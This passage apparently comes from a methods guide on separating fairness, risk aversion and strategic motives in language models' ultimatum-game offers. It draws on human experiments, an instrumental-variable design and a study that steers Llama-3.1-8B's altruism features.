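To check for this, the researcher can describe responders who behave differently from the model, for example by giving a lenient model a record of responders who rejected everything below half. If its forecasts of acceptance for low offers hardly fall, the model is probably relying too much on its own behaviour. The researcher can avoid the problem by telling the proposer the acceptance probabilities, so that the test doesn't depend on the proposer's forecasts.

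### Fairness hidden by a best response

An offer at the best response does not rule out intrinsic fairness. The pessimist offers 5 whether his β is 0, 0.3 or 2, because a lower offer would leave him with less expected money and more inequality.

If the optimist offered 4, her best response, that would show only that her β was below 0.28, assuming she was not drawn to risk. To narrow that range, the researcher can give her a series of games with different acceptance probabilities. Suppose that in every game an offer of 5 has a 98 percent chance of being accepted, and offers below 4 have the chances she originally forecast. The table shows what would make her prefer 5 to 4 at different chances of acceptance for an offer of 4.

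| Chance that responders accept 4 | Dislike of being ahead that leads to an offer of 5 | Risk aversion that leads to an offer of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | β above 0.12 | a below 0.78 |
| 90% | β above 0.28 | a below 0.47 |
| 95% | β above 0.42 | a below 0.17 |
| 98% | β above 0.50 | none |

Each column assumes that the other motive is absent. If a proposer offers 5 when an offer of 4 has a 90 percent chance of acceptance, but offers 4 when that chance is 95 percent, then either her β is between 0.28 and 0.42 or her a is between 0.17 and 0.47. Locked boxes with the same odds can show which motive explains her offers. In the last row, an offer of 4 is as safe as an offer of 5 and leaves her with more money, so risk aversion cannot explain an offer of 5.

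The series also helps to identify fixed rules, because a proposer that always offers half never switches to 4, whereas one with a moderate dislike of inequality does so when equality becomes too expensive.

### Giving people the probabilities

Besides the lottery choices, the students in the experiment by Qi and colleagues played 200 rounds of the ultimatum game as proposers. They knew that the responder was a computer that could not receive money and that its acceptance probabilities never changed. In each round, they had 200 points and a choice of four offers:

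| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 44% | **66** |
| 100 | 100 | 55% | 55 |
| 150 | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| 200 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The screen showed the probabilities to 425 of the students, while the other 209 had to learn them from experience. The students who saw the probabilities offered 74.4 points on average, and the others offered 90.8. The best offer was 50, so showing the probabilities removed about 40 percent of the average excess. Practice made little difference to the students who saw the probabilities, as their average offer fell only from 76.8 points in the first 50 rounds to 72.3 in the last 50.

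Qi and colleagues used the lottery choices to test whether risk aversion explained the remaining surplus. In this game, a proposer who cares only about money should prefer an offer of 100 to one of 50 if a is below about 0.55. Among students who saw the probabilities, those with at most mild risk aversion offered 67.4 points on average and the rest offered 79.2.

Another test measured how students handled probabilities. They guessed ten times whether a random number would be 1 or 0, knowing it had a 70 percent chance of being 1. The best strategy is to guess 1 every time, but people often guess 1 about 70 percent of the time, a mistake known as *probability matching*. Just under half of the students guessed 1 every time. Among students who saw the acceptance probabilities in the ultimatum game, those who always guessed 1 offered 66.9 points on average, while the others offered 81.3.

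Both differences remained when Qi and colleagues controlled for the students' gender, age, studies and other characteristics. Women also offered more than men, even after the researchers controlled for both test results. The 64 men who passed both tests still offered 59.4 points on average, and the 96 women who failed both offered 87.3.

The size of the surplus is hard to interpret because the best offer was also the lowest one allowed, so every mistake raised the average. Random offers would have averaged 125. Proposers who wanted only money and chose by the logit rule, with λ at about 15 points, would have averaged about 74, almost exactly what the students offered. The link with the guessing test may have a similar explanation. A student who likes to vary her guesses may also vary her offers, which in this game can only raise the average.

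But a single level of noise does not fit the individual students. Of those who saw the probabilities, 29 percent had an average offer below 55, and most of these chose 50 in all 200 rounds. Many others averaged just under 100, or half the sum. They may have been more risk-averse or made noisier choices, or they may have carried over a habit of making fair offers, which Qi and colleagues could not rule out. A version with the same odds but no mention of offers or responders would have helped separate these explanations.

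The experiment shows that people can offer well above the best response even when they know the odds and no other person can benefit. This is another reason to give a language model the locked box as a baseline.

### Changing beliefs at random

Telling proposers the rejection probabilities replaces their forecasts. A researcher can instead shift the forecasts by a random amount and see whether choices change accordingly. This helps with the problem that choices may influence forecasts, because a proposer's choice cannot have caused a random shift.

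In *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsaecker (2014) used an experiment to estimate the causal effect of beliefs. A random process changed the amount the receiver sent back, and only the sender learned about the change, so it could alter the sender's forecast without altering the receiver's choice.

Suppose senders who learn of an increase expect to get back $2 more than other senders, and send $1 more. Who learned of an increase was random, so the two groups should be equally generous on average. Each extra dollar of expected return therefore leads people to send about 50 cents more. Economists call the random change an *instrumental variable*. The calculation is valid only if the change affects the amount sent solely through the forecast.

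Costa-Gomes and colleagues found a significant effect, which supports the view that beliefs influence choices. The abstract of the earlier working paper, *Beliefs and Actions in the Trust Game*, reports that the effect was comparable to the ordinary statistical association between forecasts and choices. If senders had mainly adjusted their forecasts to justify their choices, the association should have been larger than the causal effect. But errors in the forecasts would have made the association smaller, so the two distortions may have partly cancelled out.

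A similar design could work in the ultimatum game. The researcher tells the proposer, but not the responder, that a random device will turn half of all rejections into acceptances. The optimist's chance of success then rises from 70 to 85 percent for an offer of 3, from 90 to 95 percent for an offer of 4, and from 98 to 99 percent for an offer of 5, so her best response falls from 4 to 3. If she also had a β of 0.3, she would lower her offer from 5 to 4. A proposer who always offers half would not change the offer.

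Even if the proposer misreports its expectations of rejection, this version shows whether they affect the offer. But a fair-minded proposer might also object to overruling the responder and offer more to compensate. With a language model, the researcher can run the versions with and without the device in fresh contexts, so that the model does not adjust one answer to match the other.

### Altruism features inside a model

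Researchers can also try to change a model's preferences directly and see whether its offers change. Zhang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B. They ran the dictator game with prompts that were identical except for the word "generous" or "selfish" and compared the model's activations. To make the activations easier to interpret, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits them into many simpler components called features. They identified 2,048 features, 0.024 percent of the total, strongly and consistently associated with the difference between the two prompts.

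To test whether these features affect giving, the researchers left the prompt unchanged and replaced the features' values with those recorded under the opposite prompt. With the word "generous" still in the prompt, the average gift fell from 49.1 to 30.5 percent. The features therefore help cause the difference in giving.

The researchers then combined 655 of these features into a single direction and steered the model's activations along it in other games, using prompts that didn't describe the model as generous or selfish. Generous steering raised the model's offers in the ultimatum game, and selfish steering lowered them. Steering also changed the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder. In the trust game, the average amount sent rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of the money with generous steering and fell to 2.8 percent with selfish steering.

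The direction came from a game in which nobody can reject an offer, so the result suggests that some of the same internal features affect both dictator gifts and ultimatum offers. That is evidence against a purely strategic account of this model's ultimatum offers. But the features may represent the role of a generous person, which the model can adopt in any game, rather than a preference for fairness.

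Steering might also have changed the model's forecasts of rejection, which Zhang and colleagues did not collect. Steering in the same direction changed how the model divided money between a safe and a risky investment, so its ultimatum offers may have changed partly because of a change in its attitude to risk. Steering barely changed the model's answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not make the model give different numbers in general.

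A researcher could separate these effects by measuring the acceptance curve and the box payment with and without steering. If steering raises the offer but changes neither the forecasts nor the payment, it is probably acting on something like concern for the responder. If the model also forecasts more rejections of low offers under steering, some of the increase may be strategic.

### Four versions of the experiment

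The table shows how four versions of the experiment could separate the main explanations. The proposers are hypothetical, and all state the optimist's forecasts. In the first version, the proposer states its forecasts and makes an offer. In the second, it learns that past responders accepted each offer at exactly the rates it forecast. In the third, it learns that the responder must accept any offer, including zero. In the fourth, it chooses how much to pay to try to open a locked box, with the same odds. The numbers are the units it offers or pays out of 10.

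| Hypothetical proposer | Own forecasts | Supplied probabilities | Certain acceptance | Locked box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money and acts on its stated forecasts | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wants only money but fears rejection more than it states | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wants only money and is risk-averse (a = 0.4) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mildly dislikes being ahead (β = 0.3) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Strongly dislikes being ahead (β = 0.6) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
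| Always offers half | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Wants only money but makes random mistakes | mostly 3 to 5 | mostly 3 to 5 | 0 or slightly more | mostly 3 to 5 |

All but one of the proposers who want only money can offer 5 in the first version, so the forecast and the offer alone cannot settle the question. The most useful comparison is between the version with supplied probabilities and the locked-box version. The money at stake and the odds are the same in both, so a model that regularly offers 5 to a responder but pays 4 for the box is reacting to the responder's presence. The certain-acceptance version helps show how strong that reaction is.

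A model that avoids unknown odds would make the same offers as one that acts as if rejection is more likely than it forecasts. Both would offer 5 when relying on their own forecasts and 4 when given the probabilities. Hiding the box's odds would distinguish the two, because the model that avoids unknown odds would then pay more to open the box, while a model that acts this way only about rejection by people would not.

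The researcher also has to check that the model uses the supplied probabilities. A model that ignores them will make the same offer in the first two versions, whatever its objective. Replacing the probabilities with the pessimist's forecasts makes 5 the best response, so a model that uses the figures to maximize its earnings should raise its offer from 4 to 5.

A strong dislike of inequality and a habit of offering half produce identical rows because an even split of the units is also an even split of the money. They lead to different offers in the game with 12 units, each worth three times as much to the responder. If the responder must accept any offer, a proposer with a β of 0.6 offers 3 units, which leaves both players with $9, and a proposer that always offers half offers 6.
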